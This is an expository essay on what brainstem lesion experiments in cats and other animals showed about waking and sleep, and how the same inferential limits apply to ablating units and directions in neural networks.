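# What brainstem lesion studies of arousal show about causal role, and where the same limits apply to ablation in neural networks

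## The reticular formation, trained networks and ways of damaging each

The reticular formation is a loosely bounded core of cells and fibres that runs through the brainstem, the stalk joining the brain to the spinal cord. From the 1930s onwards, physiologists made lesions at different heights in it, mostly in cats. A lesion is lasting damage to nervous tissue, caused by accident, disease or experiment. Animals with lesions near the top were comatose or slept for most of the day, while those with lesions further down sometimes stayed awake for abnormally long. Physiologists used these results to draw a map of the brainstem, with a waking region in the upper part and a sleep region below that inhibits it.

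In the brainstem, rostral lesions (towards the forebrain) cause hypersomnia and caudal lesions (towards the spinal cord) cause insomnia, so the argument is that waking and sleep reside in those regions. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, make a similar argument. They delete one component (a unit), or one pattern of activity spread over many components (a direction), and see which behaviour disappears. They then infer that the corresponding feature resides in what they deleted. Both are claims of localisation, meaning that a function depends on, or resides in, a particular part. A function can depend on a part without residing in it, and much of the trouble with both arguments comes from treating the two as the same.

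Some researchers make the same kind of claim about neural networks. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a test modelled on brain research to select neurons in language models. Performance fell when they set these neurons' activity to zero, and they argued that the neurons constitute a "language network". *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes this conclusion, arguing that the selected neurons may simply have been outliers. Research on neural networks also shares vocabulary with brain research. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call ablation the simplest intervention on both artificial and biological networks, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) borrows its method from the study of patients who lose language after brain damage.

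### The brainstem and what lies above it

The brainstem consists of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain, in order from the spinal cord upward. The forebrain begins above the midbrain. Deep inside the forebrain, the hypothalamus regulates functions such as hunger and body temperature, and the thalamus passes most sensory signals on to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The basal forebrain is on the underside of the brain, near the front.

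A neuron has a cell body and an axon, a thin fibre that carries its signals, sometimes over a long distance. Cell bodies often form clusters, which anatomists call nuclei. The human reticular formation contains close to a hundred nuclei, many with unclear boundaries, and axons run between them in all directions. The axons that matter most for arousal ascend, some to the thalamus and others, by a route nearer the front of the brainstem, to the hypothalamus and basal forebrain. Both routes ultimately affect the cortex.

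Many axons in any given region are fibres of passage, which run through it but begin and end elsewhere. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) mentions one bundle of them, the central tegmental tract, which runs towards the cortex from two often-discussed nuclei, the locus coeruleus and the parabrachial nucleus. A lesion higher up the tract can cut those nuclei off from the cortex without damaging their cell bodies.

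Textbooks group the ascending pathways under the name "ascending reticular activating system". *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets* describes how the system's definition has changed. In the 1940s and 1950s, the name meant the brainstem reticular formation. By the end of the century, it meant a set of nuclei, some of them outside the reticular formation, that release chemical messengers such as acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin. Since then, attention has shifted to neurons in and near the parabrachial nucleus that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. *High Resolution Postmortem MRI Discovers Developing Structural Connectivity*, an imaging study of human brains after death, examined 27 candidate regions across the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain. Claims that waking resides in this system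 have therefore referred to rather different tissue in different decades.

### Waking, sleep and coma

A comatose patient can look asleep but, unlike a sleeper, does not wake when shaken. *Dysfunction of the Paraventricular Hypothalamic Nucleus Area Induces Hypersomnia in Patients* describes hypersomnia as prolonged sleep at night with excessive sleepiness by day. Insomnia in a patient means trouble falling asleep, frequent waking and broken sleep, but in a lesioned animal it usually means only that the animal is awake more than normal.

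The early literature did not always distinguish sleep from coma. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* quotes the neurosurgeon French, who worked with one of the discoverers of the reticular activating effect, warning of "a possible conflict in terminology" between the two. The distinction affects how to read the map, because an animal left comatose by an upper lesion may have lost ordinary sleep as well as waking. The insomnia half of the map also seems to rest more on animal experiments than on clinical evidence, since *Post-stroke insomnia* notes that patients with recent brainstem strokes often show sleepiness or impaired consciousness instead of typical insomnia.

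To score these states, experimenters combine three records. The electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up the electrical activity of the cortex, the electromyogram (EMG) picks up muscle activity, and an observer or a camera follows behaviour. The mouse study *Chronic neuropeptide S treatment improves sleep architecture and reduces Aβ-related pathology* gives a typical set of rules. Its scorers went through the recordings in 30-second pieces and assigned each piece to one state:

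- Waking: small, fast EEG waves, mostly between 14.5 and 60 cycles per second, with active muscles.
- Non-REM sleep: large, slow waves, mostly between 0.5 and 4 cycles per second, with reduced muscle tone.
- REM (rapid-eye-movement) sleep: small waves, mostly between 4.5 and 8.5 cycles per second, with muscles almost silent apart from twitches.

Other laboratories divide the recording into shorter pieces; *Temporal ablation of the ciliary protein IFT88 alters normal brainwave patterns* uses ten-second ones. Scoring in both studies involved judgement. The neuropeptide study applied no fixed cutoff for wave size, and scorers in both inspected the traces by eye.

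Physiologists call fast, low-voltage cortical activity EEG activation and commonly take it as a sign of waking. The sign is imperfect because the EEG of REM sleep can look much like that of waking, which is why the muscle record matters. Behaviour is also an imperfect sign, because a lesion can abolish the outward signs of waking, such as opening the eyes or responding to the surroundings, without abolishing waking. For example, a cut through a cat's midbrain also severs the fibres that descend from the forebrain to the spinal cord, so the cat cannot walk about even if it is awake. The experimenter then has little besides the EEG and the eyes to go by.

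An animal can also behave as if awake before its EEG returns to a waking pattern. Grady and colleagues describe cats from which an experimenter had removed nearly the whole thalamus. The animals were awake and moving within one to three days, but a normal waking EEG took ten days to return. A scorer using only the EEG might have recorded them as asleep for a week while they were moving around.

### Ways of damaging a brain

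Transection, the least selective method, cuts across the brainstem and severs everything passing through that level in either direction. Frédéric Bremer made the classic transections in cats, at the midbrain and where the brainstem meets the spinal cord. Such a cut can show the level at which something important lies or passes, but not which cells or fibres were responsible.

An electrolytic lesion is a small burn. The experimenter lowers an electrode to a chosen point and passes a current through it. The strength and duration of the current set the size of the burn, as *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* confirmed in pigs and sheep. Experimenters can therefore search within a level of the brainstem as well as between levels. But the burn also destroys every axon that crosses the spot. *The Discovery and Characterization of Targeted Perikaryal-Specific Brain Lesions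 With Excitotoxins* explains that those axons degenerate in both directions, so the change in behaviour may come from damage to neurons far from the electrode.

Cell-body toxins address that problem by killing neurons while leaving most passing axons intact. Ibotenic acid, the standard example, overstimulates neurons until they die. In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) list the sparing of axons among the main advantages, and the difficulty of telling how far the toxin has spread as the main drawback. Arousal researchers have used ibotenic acid in the thalamus and the basal forebrain.

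Narrower methods are designed to kill one type of cell and spare its neighbours. *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity* (Zhantleuova, Karimova and colleagues, 2025) describes two toxins used for this, saporin and diphtheria toxin, which both kill a cell by stopping it from making proteins. To target certain cells, an experimenter can attach the toxin to a molecule that only those cells take up, or use a genetic method so that only those cells make the toxin or let it in.

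A cell-selective lesion uses a toxin or genetic method to kill cell bodies, or one type of cell, while largely sparing passing fibres. These lesions are not always as selective as intended. Orexin-saporin should kill only neurons with receptors for orexin, a wake-promoting messenger, but Grady and colleagues reported that it also killed other kinds of neurons in the parabrachial region. A milder genetic method deletes a single gene from a region without killing cells. One group used it in the parabrachial nucleus to remove the gene that neurons need to release glutamate, which left the cells alive but without their fast excitatory signal.

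Reversible silencing turns tissue off temporarily without removing it. Muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory messenger, takes 10 to 20 minutes to act fully and wears off within hours. It works on cell bodies and their branches but does not affect fibres of passage (axons that only run through the area), whereas lidocaine and tetrodotoxin block those fibres too, as *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* points out. Cooling also affects fibres of passage.

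Genetic silencing methods give chosen cells a protein that responds to light (optogenetics) or to a designer drug (chemogenetics). Light can act within milliseconds, but it can also harm the tissue. The body converts some of the usual designer drug into clozapine, a psychiatric drug that acts on many receptors. Reversibility is separate from selectivity, since a lidocaine block wears off but is hardly more selective than a lesion made by burning.

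### Units, layers and directions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Each layer takes its input from the activations of earlier layers. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

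Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it. Specialists call this running sum the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens it to a shared memory.

Attention heads and MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, both add to the running sum. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, for example, the word "plays" can take on information from "Jordan". MLP layers process each token's list separately. At the end, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Because the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can work out what one head or layer contributed and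 remove it. "Unit" here means any built-in part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or something larger.

A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents, such as "this review is favourable". Features often don't have their own neurons, and many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. The leading explanation is that networks encode more features than they have neurons, so features must share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

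A feature can correspond to a direction instead of a single neuron. Suppose a toy network has two neurons, A and B. Formal writing raises both by the same amount, while the past tense raises A and lowers B by equal amounts. Neither neuron alone represents formality or tense, but the average of the two gives the formality, and half of A minus B gives the tense. If A is 4 and B is 2, formality is 3 and tense is 1. On a graph with A and B as its axes, each feature corresponds to a diagonal line. For a real model, the graph has thousands of axes, and a direction is a line in that space.

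There is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with single positions in the list, because no operation there treats those positions as special. Single neurons inside an MLP layer are more likely to be meaningful, because the simple rule acts on each one separately. Directions also have limits. Barez and colleagues cite features that no single direction captures, and they warn that finding a direction that controls a model's refusals does not rule out other representations of refusal in the model.

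### What ablation does

To ablate part of a network, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of its activity partway through and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input. The researcher can ablate a unit, which overwrites that unit's output, or a direction, which removes only the part of the activity that lies along one line. In the toy network, setting A to zero changes the readings for both formality and tense. Ablating the formality direction leaves A at 1 and B at −1, so formality falls to zero and tense stays at 1.

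The effect of an ablation can depend on whether it removes a single unit or a direction. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a single unit that tracked the difference between function words and content words barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the corresponding direction raised the model's error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

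Ablation studies usually include a comparison with random deletion, because almost any damage does some harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 0.5% of units most closely tied to grammar in a set of language models. Scores on a grammar test fell by 5.34% on average, against 0.97% when the same number of random units were ablated, and the paper took this as evidence that the chosen units are causally involved. When 5% of units were ablated, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the choice of units mattered much less.

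What the researcher measures afterwards also matters. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) deleted a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment in three language models. Sentiment classification accuracy dropped, whereas deleting random directions did not lower it. However, the classifier was a separate program trained on the intact models' activations. The drop shows that the deletion removed the information from the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the models' own answers depended on that information.

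Of the methods used on brains, reversible silencing is the most similar to ablation in a neural network, because the weights stay as they were and the next run starts from an undamaged network. A researcher can therefore test thousands of different deletions on the same network and compare each with the intact original on identical inputs, which no experimenter can do with a cat.

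## How lesions tied waking to the upper brainstem and sleep to the lower

Textbooks sometimes state, without a citation, that lesions of the upper (rostral) brainstem cause hypersomnia and lesions of the lower (caudal) brainstem cause insomnia, so the lower part inhibits the upper. This summary combines results from separate experiments. The evidence on upper brainstem lesions comes from about three decades of work with human patients, rats, cats and monkeys, most of it complete by 1950. The evidence on lower brainstem lesions is more recent and comes from fewer experiments, mainly a set of cuts that a group in Pisa made through the middle of the cat's pons in the late 1950s and the lesions that Michel Jouvet, in Lyon, made in a row of midline nuclei in the 1960s.

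### Sleepy patients and sleepless patients

Before the First World War, most neurologists denied that any specific part of the brain controlled sleep. In 1914 the French neurologist Dejerine stated, "Sleep cannot be localized." An epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, an inflammation of the brain, began to change this view two years later. Many patients fell into a stupor that lasted weeks or months, though doctors could usually rouse them. About 10% of patients, according to Discover's *100 Years Later*, instead could not sleep.

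In *Sleep as a Problem of Localization*, von Economo (1930), the Viennese physician who first described the disease, inferred where the damage lay mostly from the symptoms that accompanied each sleep disturbance. Sleepy patients tended to have paralysed eye muscles and drooping eyelids. The nuclei that move the eyes sit at the top of the midbrain, so he placed the damage just in front of them, in the posterior wall of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the forebrain. Sleepless patients tended to have chorea (involuntary jerking movements), which physicians linked to the corpus striatum, a structure further forward. He therefore placed their damage towards the front, in the ventricle's side walls.

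Some of von Economo's colleagues thought that the infection was poisoning the whole brain. He answered that tumours, haemorrhages and Wernicke's disease also produced stupor when they affected the same region, so the location of the damage mattered more than the disease that caused it. But he conceded that autopsies had not given a more exact location. He used the word "center" cautiously, to mean grey matter of primary importance to normal sleep rather than a narrow site that contains sleep.

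Walle Nauta tested the idea in rats in the Netherlands during the Second World War. He made lesions similar to those von Economo had found in patients (Konadhode, Pelluru and Shiromani, 2015, *Neurons containing orexin or melanin concentrating hormone reciprocally regulate wake and sleep*). He had no EEG machine, so he judged the rats' state by watching them. Like von Economo, he concluded that the posterior hypothalamus contains a region for waking and the anterior hypothalamus contains one for sleep. Nauta chose where to make the lesions, which removed the main weakness of the clinical evidence.

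Von Economo's map runs in the opposite direction to the textbook account, but the two do not conflict because they cover different parts of the brain. In his patients, damage further forward went with insomnia and damage further back with sleepiness. His insomnia region lies in the forebrain, well in front of the brainstem, and his sleepiness region borders the top of the midbrain. The patients and the rats therefore support a waking region at or just above the top of the brainstem, but they provide no evidence of a sleep region lower down. Together, the two maps give three zones from front to back. Insomnia follows damage to the first or third, and sleepiness or coma follows damage to the second.

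### Bremer's two cuts

In 1935, Bremer added EEG evidence to the argument by publishing the results of two transections in cats. A cut through the midbrain left what he called the *cerveau isolé* (isolated forebrain), and the cortex then produced large, slow waves like those of sleep. A cut at the top of the spinal cord left the *encéphale isolé* (isolated brain), and the EEG kept alternating between waking and sleep.

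Because the cat with the lower cut still had waking periods, the forebrain did not need the spinal cord, or any sensation that arrives through it, to wake. The cat with the upper cut had lost those periods, at least at first, so something between the two cuts had to matter for waking. Most of the brainstem lies between them, and the comparison did not show which parts mattered.

Bremer thought the midbrain cut caused sleep because it blocked sensation. After the lower cut, the brain still receives signals from the face, the ears and the organs of balance, through nerves that enter the brainstem directly. After the midbrain cut, only smell and sight remain. Jouvet (1967), in *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep*, quotes Bremer's explanation that the cut had stopped a "steady flow of excitatory impulses" on which waking depends. On this account, the brainstem carries sensation to the cortex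 but does not itself produce waking, and a forebrain cut off from sensation falls asleep.

The explanation suited a wider theory of the time that sleep is no more than the end of waking. The sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman defended this theory, and distinguished falling asleep, which implies that something starts, from failing to stay awake, which implies only that something stops. If the theory is right, there is no need to look for a region that produces sleep. Von Economo had thought instead that sleep was an active inhibition of the cortex and thalamus, because a sleeper can wake in an instant, which is hard to explain by a chemical change in the blood.

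### Stimulation and burns in the midbrain

In 1949, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun undermined the sensory explanation with an experiment that began with stimulation rather than damage. They passed electrical pulses into the brainstems of cats, many of them lightly anaesthetised, at points from the medulla up to the thalamus. Pulses at 50 to 300 per second replaced the slow EEG activity with fast, low-voltage activity. The change appeared across the whole cortex at once and outlasted the stimulus (Babb, 1969, *Reticular Control of Cortical Unit Activity in the Cat*).

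Moruzzi and Magoun then tested whether the current was only exciting nearby sensory tracts, which would have been consistent with Bremer's account. They cut the main tracts for touch and hearing on both sides, and the effect persisted. Burns in the midbrain tegmentum, the central part of the midbrain that contains its reticular formation, abolished the effect, while burns at the sides and underside of the midbrain did not. They concluded that a second ascending route, separate from the classical sensory tracts, activates the cortex. This route became known as the ascending reticular activating system.

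Stimulation can show that activity in a region is enough to arouse a cat, but not that the cat needs the region to stay awake. Grady and colleagues point out that stimulating many other brain regions, or even nerves outside the brain, can wake an animal. They also call the method crude, since the pulses came much faster than most brainstem neurons fire and spread through large volumes of tissue.

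In 1949 and 1950, Donald Lindsley and colleagues, including Magoun, provided the evidence that waking depends on the upper brainstem. They first repeated and extended Bremer's cuts in cats. The EEG still alternated normally between waking and sleep patterns after transections in the upper spinal cord or the caudal pons, but it became slow after damage at or in front of the junction between pons and midbrain. They then made burns instead of transections. Burns in the midbrain tegmentum slowed the EEG even though they left the sensory tracts at the sides largely intact, while burns in the lateral and dorsal midbrain, which interrupt those tracts, did not slow it.

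The burns are the best evidence linking waking to the upper brainstem, because they destroyed the sensory tracts and the tegmentum separately, whereas Bremer's midbrain cut had severed both. Waking survived the loss of the sensory tracts alone, but loss of the tegmentum alone abolished the EEG sign of waking. Bremer's explanation predicts the opposite in both cases. But the burns could not separate the cells of the tegmentum from the fibres that run through it, so they identified the level and the position across the brainstem where damage had this effect, but not the neurons responsible.

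Other animals gave similar results. Magoun and his collaborators made cats and macaques comatose by damaging the upward projections of the reticular formation, according to *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*. A Japanese group took up the question after a patient fell into a coma following an exploratory puncture of the brainstem. They pushed glass rods into the brainstems of awake cats and monkeys, which rapidly became comatose when a rod damaged the pontine tegmentum on one side, just inward of the locus coeruleus.

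Most of the animals had a slow EEG or were in coma, so few had hypersomnia in the ordinary sense. Either sign could occur without the other. Jouvet cites animals with midbrain lesions that behaved as if awake, although a painful stimulus no longer activated their EEG. Animals with small burns in the posterior hypothalamus behaved as if comatose, but their EEG could still become activated. He took this to mean that waking behaviour depends on the hypothalamus, as von Economo's patients had suggested, and that the upper reticular formation matters more for activating the cortex.

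### A few millimetres of pons

Lindsley's cuts had narrowed the search to the region between the caudal pons and the midbrain, and the next investigators narrowed it further with more cuts. If the forebrain in front of a complete cut still shows periods of waking, nothing behind the cut is necessary for them. If it does not, the cut has removed something necessary or severed its connections. When two cuts have different outcomes, investigators make the next cut between them.

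One pair of cuts fell on either side of the roots of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face into the pons. Cats cut immediately in front of the roots became comatose, while cats cut immediately behind them did not. The obvious difference was whether the nerve was still connected to the brain in front of the cut, so the investigators proposed that sensation from the face keeps the brain awake. This narrowed Bremer's explanation to a single nerve. The proposal had some independent support, because Roger, Rossi and Zirondoli had found in 1956 that removing sensory input to the pons brought on a slow EEG.

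In 1958 and 1959, Batini and colleagues in Pisa tested the proposal by changing the angle of the cut. They burned through the middle of the pons, in front of the trigeminal roots. This separated the forebrain from the trigeminal nerve, as the coma-producing cut had, but left more of the upper tegmentum attached to the forebrain. If facial sensation maintained waking, these cats should have been comatose.

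Cats with midpontine lesions were awake for longer than normal cats. Babb reports that their EEG was activated for 78% of the time on average (plus or minus 10), against 37% (plus or minus 12) in normal cats. A second lesion further forward then produced coma. The midpontine cats had only smell and sight left, and the second lesion removed neither, so the loss of waking had to come from the loss of tissue or its connections.

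The EEG alone would be weak evidence for this. In *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat*, Jouvet (1961) objected that Bremer and Batini had both relied mainly on cortical records, and gave examples of how these can mislead. Ether anaesthesia and REM sleep can both produce a fast EEG. A cat with a midbrain cut has a slow EEG, yet it miaows and makes fleeing movements when hurt, because the brainstem behind the cut still controls the body. REM sleep also contributes to a normal cat's fast activity, so the 37% does not measure waking alone. Babb recorded from single neurons in the cortex and found that a fast or a slow EEG could accompany either high or low neuronal activity.

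The midpontine cats could still move their eyes vertically, because the nuclei that control this movement lie in front of the cut. They followed objects up and down, focused on nearby ones and widened their pupils at the sight of a mouse. Experimenters could also condition the pupil response. This alertness lasted several days, too long for irritation of the cut tissue to be a likely cause. Cats with a cut further forward, at or in front of the upper pons, showed none of these eye signs of waking during the first days. The eye signs therefore matched the EEG in both groups, which answers much of Jouvet's objection.

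In order from the spinal cord upward, the cuts in cats gave this picture in the days after surgery:

| Level of the cut | Investigators | EEG in front of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Between brainstem and spinal cord | Bremer | Alternates between waking and sleep |
| Caudal pons | Lindsley and colleagues | Alternates between waking and sleep |
| Middle of the pons | Batini and colleagues | Activated 78% of the time |
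| Front edge of the pons | Batini and colleagues | Mostly slow |
| Midbrain | Bremer; Lindsley and colleagues | Slow |

Waking rose well above normal after the midpontine cut but collapsed when the cut was made a few millimetres further forward. If the forebrain only needed a certain amount of brainstem or sensation, waking would have fallen step by step as the cut moved forward. Surgical shock does not easily explain the difference, because the operations were nearly the same size. The simplest explanation is that something in front of the midpontine cut supports waking and something behind it supports sleep.

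Jouvet reports that a cut through one side of the brainstem at the middle of the pons produced a fast EEG in the hemisphere on that side, while a similar cut a few millimetres further forward produced a slow one. The other hemisphere of the same cat served as the comparison, so differences between cats in health, temperature or blood chemistry could not explain the result.

Burns within the upper pons narrowed the waking region from most of the brainstem, as it was understood in 1935, to a small zone around the border between the pons and midbrain. This was about as small an area as the method allowed. Camacho-Evangelista and Reinoso-Suárez found in 1964 that small burns reliably produced a slow EEG when they fell in the nucleus reticularis pontis oralis, a part of the reticular formation in the front of the pons. Burns in the surrounding tissue had variable effects. Jouvet likewise placed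 the most important area in the front of this nucleus and the adjoining back part of the midbrain tegmentum.

The sleep region was harder to locate. Several experiments, including ones that cooled or drugged the lower brainstem, suggested it was in the medulla, but the half-cuts suggested the posterior pons. A half-cut a few millimetres behind the midpontine level left the two hemispheres alike, although it should have cut off any influence from the medulla on one side. Yet large lesions of the posterior pontine reticular formation did not prevent sleep. Neither did burning, on both sides, the medullary area that investigators suspected most, around the nucleus of the solitary tract. Destroying any one candidate region had a weak effect, unlike the strong and repeatable effect of disconnecting them all.

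*Cerveau isole and pretrigmental rats* reports the same contrast between the two levels in rats. At first, animals with the midbrain cut lacked the waking EEG and those with the pontine cut lacked the sleep EEG, but most recovered the full cycle from the second day.

### Jouvet's raphe lesions

Jouvet identified the raphe nuclei as a more specific candidate for the sleep region. These nuclei form a narrow strip along the midline from the medulla to the back of the midbrain. In the early 1960s, Dahlström and Fuxe used a new staining method that made neurons glow in different colours according to their chemical messenger. They found nearly all the cell bodies containing serotonin in the raphe. An experimenter could therefore remove most of the brain's serotonin neurons by destroying that strip of tissue.

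In *Biogenic Amines and the States of Sleep*, Jouvet (1969) describes recording cats with raphe lesions continuously for 10 to 13 days through permanently implanted electrodes. He then killed each cat, measured how much of the raphe the lesion had destroyed, and compared the serotonin in the rest of its brain with that in sham-operated cats. Cats that had lost 80 to 90% of the raphe showed no behavioural or EEG signs of sleep for the first three to four days. Non-REM sleep then returned but never took up more than 10% of the recording time, and REM sleep did not return.

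These cats were therefore awake at least 90% of the time. By the figures Jouvet used, a normal cat is awake for about 31% of the day and spends 53% in non-REM sleep and 16% in REM sleep. One lesioned cat, whose brain sections he published, averaged 8% non-REM sleep over 12 days. In a review two years earlier, he had given a slightly different account, in which the cats stayed awake continuously for four or five days and both kinds of sleep fell by 80 to 90% over the first two weeks.

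The effect also varied with the size of the lesion. Cats that lost less than 15% of the raphe slept normally, and those that lost the front or back half had a milder insomnia that began to ease after two days. Brain serotonin fell along with sleep, while noradrenaline did not change. This graded relation is better evidence than a single dramatic case, because sleep loss from general surgical damage would be less likely to track one messenger so closely.

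A drug experiment gave the same result without a lesion. Cats given p-chlorophenylalanine, which blocks serotonin production, behaved normally for a day and then became almost completely sleepless after about 30 hours. A small dose of the substance the brain converts into serotonin bypassed the block and restored normal sleep for 6 to 10 hours. Jouvet wanted the lesions as well because the drug also affects serotonin outside the brain. Later work on body temperature has complicated the serotonin explanation.

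Jouvet thought that the raphe might also explain the results in the midpontine cats, because a cut through the middle of the pons separates the forebrain from the raphe nuclei behind the cut. From his lesion data, he estimated that a cat that lost those nuclei would sleep about 20% of the time. In Batini's cats, the EEG was not activated 22% of the time. The figures agree closely, but they measure slightly different things: sleep in a whole cat and slow activity in an isolated forebrain.

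Raphe lesions produced the most convincing insomnia in support of the idea that the lower brainstem promotes sleep, but they fit that idea badly because the raphe runs almost the full length of the brainstem. In the 1967 figures, destroying either the front or the back half of the raphe reduced non-REM sleep by 50 to 60%. If the upper brainstem strictly promoted waking and the lower brainstem sleep, damage to the front half should have made the cats sleepier.

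### The conclusions the investigators drew

Bremer revised his explanation after the discovery of the reticular activating system. He now proposed that the forebrain sleeps because it loses drive from the reticular formation, not because sensation stops. In his account, reticular neurons tire during waking and excite one another less and less, until a drop in sensory input makes their activity collapse, which he compared to an avalanche. He now treated the brainstem as a source of waking rather than just a pathway for sensory signals, but he still saw sleep as only the absence of waking. Moruzzi and Magoun first explained sleep in a similar way.

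Batini and colleagues rejected the trigeminal explanation and concluded that waking depends on "a small amount of nervous tissue lying in the rostral part of the pons". Their results also gave the strongest reason to drop the passive view of sleep. A cat with a cut at the spinal cord still sleeps and wakes, but one with a midpontine cut is mostly awake. If sleep were just a loss of drive, removing the lower brainstem should not have reduced it. Batini and colleagues inferred that something between those two cuts normally damps the activating system.

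Jouvet added other objections to the passive view in 1967. Electrical stimulation of some regions can bring on sleep, and fatigue does not easily explain why a caged animal sleeps 60% of the day. He also doubted that coma after a midbrain lesion could serve as a model of sleep, citing a patient of the neurologist Lhermitte whose midbrain reticular formation had been completely destroyed. The patient had drooping eyelids, did not move or speak and looked comatose, but could answer complicated questions by bending a forearm. A cat in the same condition could not have shown that it was awake.

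By then Jouvet had "little doubt" that the structures responsible for sleep behaviour lay mainly in the lower brainstem, as he wrote in *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep*. He thought the forebrain, particularly the cortex, was necessary for the slow waves of the EEG but not necessarily for sleep. Two years later he wrote that the field had moved from seeing sleep as passive rest to seeing it as a succession of active processes.

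However, he did not go as far as the textbook sentence. He wrote that how the lower structures act was "still unknown" and found no evidence that they act directly on the reticular activating system. They might instead influence the thalamus or the cortex, and the cortex might then quieten the reticular formation. French, Magoun's collaborator, was also cautious about the rostral half. He advised against calling the activating system a centre of wakefulness, because its activity shows only through its effects on other structures, such as the posterior hypothalamus and the cortex.

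## What a deficit after damage does and does not imply

Burns in the midbrain tegmentum slowed the EEG of Lindsley's cats, and physiologists concluded that the region keeps a cat awake. Researchers who ablate an attention head and see a language model's score fall often reason in the same way. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The damage removed the named part and nothing else.
2. The rest of the system kept working as before.
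3. No other part took over the lost function.
4. The measure tracks the function.
5. The loss is specific to that function and does not reflect a general decline.

If all five hold, the part serves the function.

If other tissue takes over the function of the damaged cells, the deficit gets smaller, so a deficit that appears anyway is, if anything, stronger evidence of a causal role. Inferring that role from a deficit therefore doesn't require assuming that nothing took over, but it does require the other four premises. If a burn cut passing fibres, disturbed distant tissue, changed only the EEG, or left the cat too ill to do anything, the burned cells may have little to do with waking.

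When damage causes no deficit, the main worry is that other tissue may have taken over the function. Large lesions of the posterior pontine reticular formation did not prevent sleep, but this rules the region out only if no other tissue can produce sleep in its place, the measure is sensitive enough to detect a loss, and no second disturbance is hiding it. Damage to surrounding tissue matters less, because an animal that sleeps normally without a nucleus and its surroundings can usually do without both. But the damage to the nucleus itself has to be complete. Jouvet's cats slept normally after losing less than 15% of the raphe, which does not show that the raphe has no role in sleep.

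The premise that the rest kept working as before requires the remaining parts to follow their usual rules and stay within their usual range of activity. Anything downstream of the damage will still behave differently, because it receives different input. A network's fixed weights ensure that the remaining parts follow the same rules, but their activity can still leave its usual range. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that setting a head to zero creates activity the model never encountered in training. Part of the measured effect may come from the later layers' response to this unfamiliar input.

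### Needed for, contributes to, computes, stores

A part is necessary for a function if the function never occurs without it. It is sufficient if its activity guarantees the function, whatever else is happening. It contributes causally if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes how often or how well the function occurs in at least some circumstances.

Jouvet's lesions show that the raphe contributes to sleep, but they do not settle whether it is necessary. Some non-REM sleep returned in cats that had lost 80 to 90% of the raphe, either because they could sleep without it or because the surviving part was enough.

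The claim that a part computes something is stronger than the claim that it is needed for a result or contributes to it. It means that the part itself carries out the operation that produces the result. Bremer's midbrain cut, for example, would have slowed the EEG whether the brainstem only carried sensation to the cortex, as he first thought, or drove the cortex itself, as he later thought, so the slowing could not show which account was right.

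If a part stores information, it holds that information between uses, so rewriting the part should change what the system knows. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 with causal tracing, which scrambles a prompt and then restores the activity of one layer at a time to see where the right answer comes back. They found that the layers where tracing located a fact did not predict the best layers to edit in order to change it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this result among the known pitfalls of such interventions.

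Huang ranks five claims about a part from weakest to strongest: its activity correlates with a behaviour, a separate program can read the relevant information from it, intervening on it changes the behaviour, the change is specific to that behaviour, and the researcher knows what operation the part performs. Ablation with good controls can show that the change is specific, but identifying the operation takes other kinds of experiment.

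### The effect of an ablation as a number

For a network, the size of a deficit has a simple definition:

*effect of part P = average over inputs x of [score of the intact network on x − score on x with P replaced]*

A positive effect means that the part was helping on average. Suppose an intact network scores 5, 4 and 6 on three prompts, and the ablated network scores 2, 4 and 6. The effect is (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1, although the score fell by 3 on the first prompt and did not change on the other two.

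The effect of an ablation depends on more than which part is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task by a range of prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, and changing any of these can change the effect. The value that replaces the part's output can also change it. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Some researchers instead use an average, a value from another input, or a constant chosen to do the least harm.

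Huang used this calculation on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Each input was four words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. The score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and measured their effects again on the other half. The average was 0.412, which means that removing one of these heads typically cut the probability of the correct word by about a third. For randomly chosen heads, the average was 0.029, a cut of about 3%.

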